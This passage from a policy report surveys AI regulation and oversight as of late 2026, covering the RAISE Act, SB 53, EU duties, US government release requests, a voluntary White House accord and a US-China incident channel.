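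The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has imposed similar duties since January 2026. Neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI. A federal law could replace them. Anthropic's draft bill would have partly done so, although thezvi reports that Amodei now opposes broad federal pre-emption of state law.

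The EU's delay matters less for AGI than the dates suggest, because the high-risk duties mostly cover particular uses, such as choosing job applicants, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were not designed to control AI that a company uses internally to do research. The EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. If AGI arrives in 2027, the loss of Illinois's audits would matter more, because outside scrutiny would be most useful while companies are automating their research.

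### Voluntary agreements and government requests

Governments can act faster without new laws. Hiscott and colleagues report that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's capabilities. It had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cybersecurity capabilities. These interventions took effect before general release, when a law starting in 2028 would not yet have applied. They controlled who could use a finished model but not how its developer used it for research.

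KSL reports that the Trump administration has otherwise encouraged companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee on each company's board. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its value depends on whether companies give the auditors enough access and act on their findings. Nvidia and Meta could both sign because the accord calls for oversight of development, not a slower pace.

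The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in his essay of 30 November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and the talks could prepare for a treaty. However, neither lets the two countries count each other's chips or inspect each other's training runs, which a plan like the AI Futures Project's would need.

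If a developer built a Superhuman AI Researcher in July 2027 and used it only internally, the company would have to follow the reporting rules in California and New York, and an auditor working under the accord might be examining its controls. Trump could ask the company to stop, as his officials have asked companies to limit releases. But the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the accord would not require the company to wait before using the system to develop a successor. The only waiting period in use at the end of November was Anthropic's own, which was 14 days.
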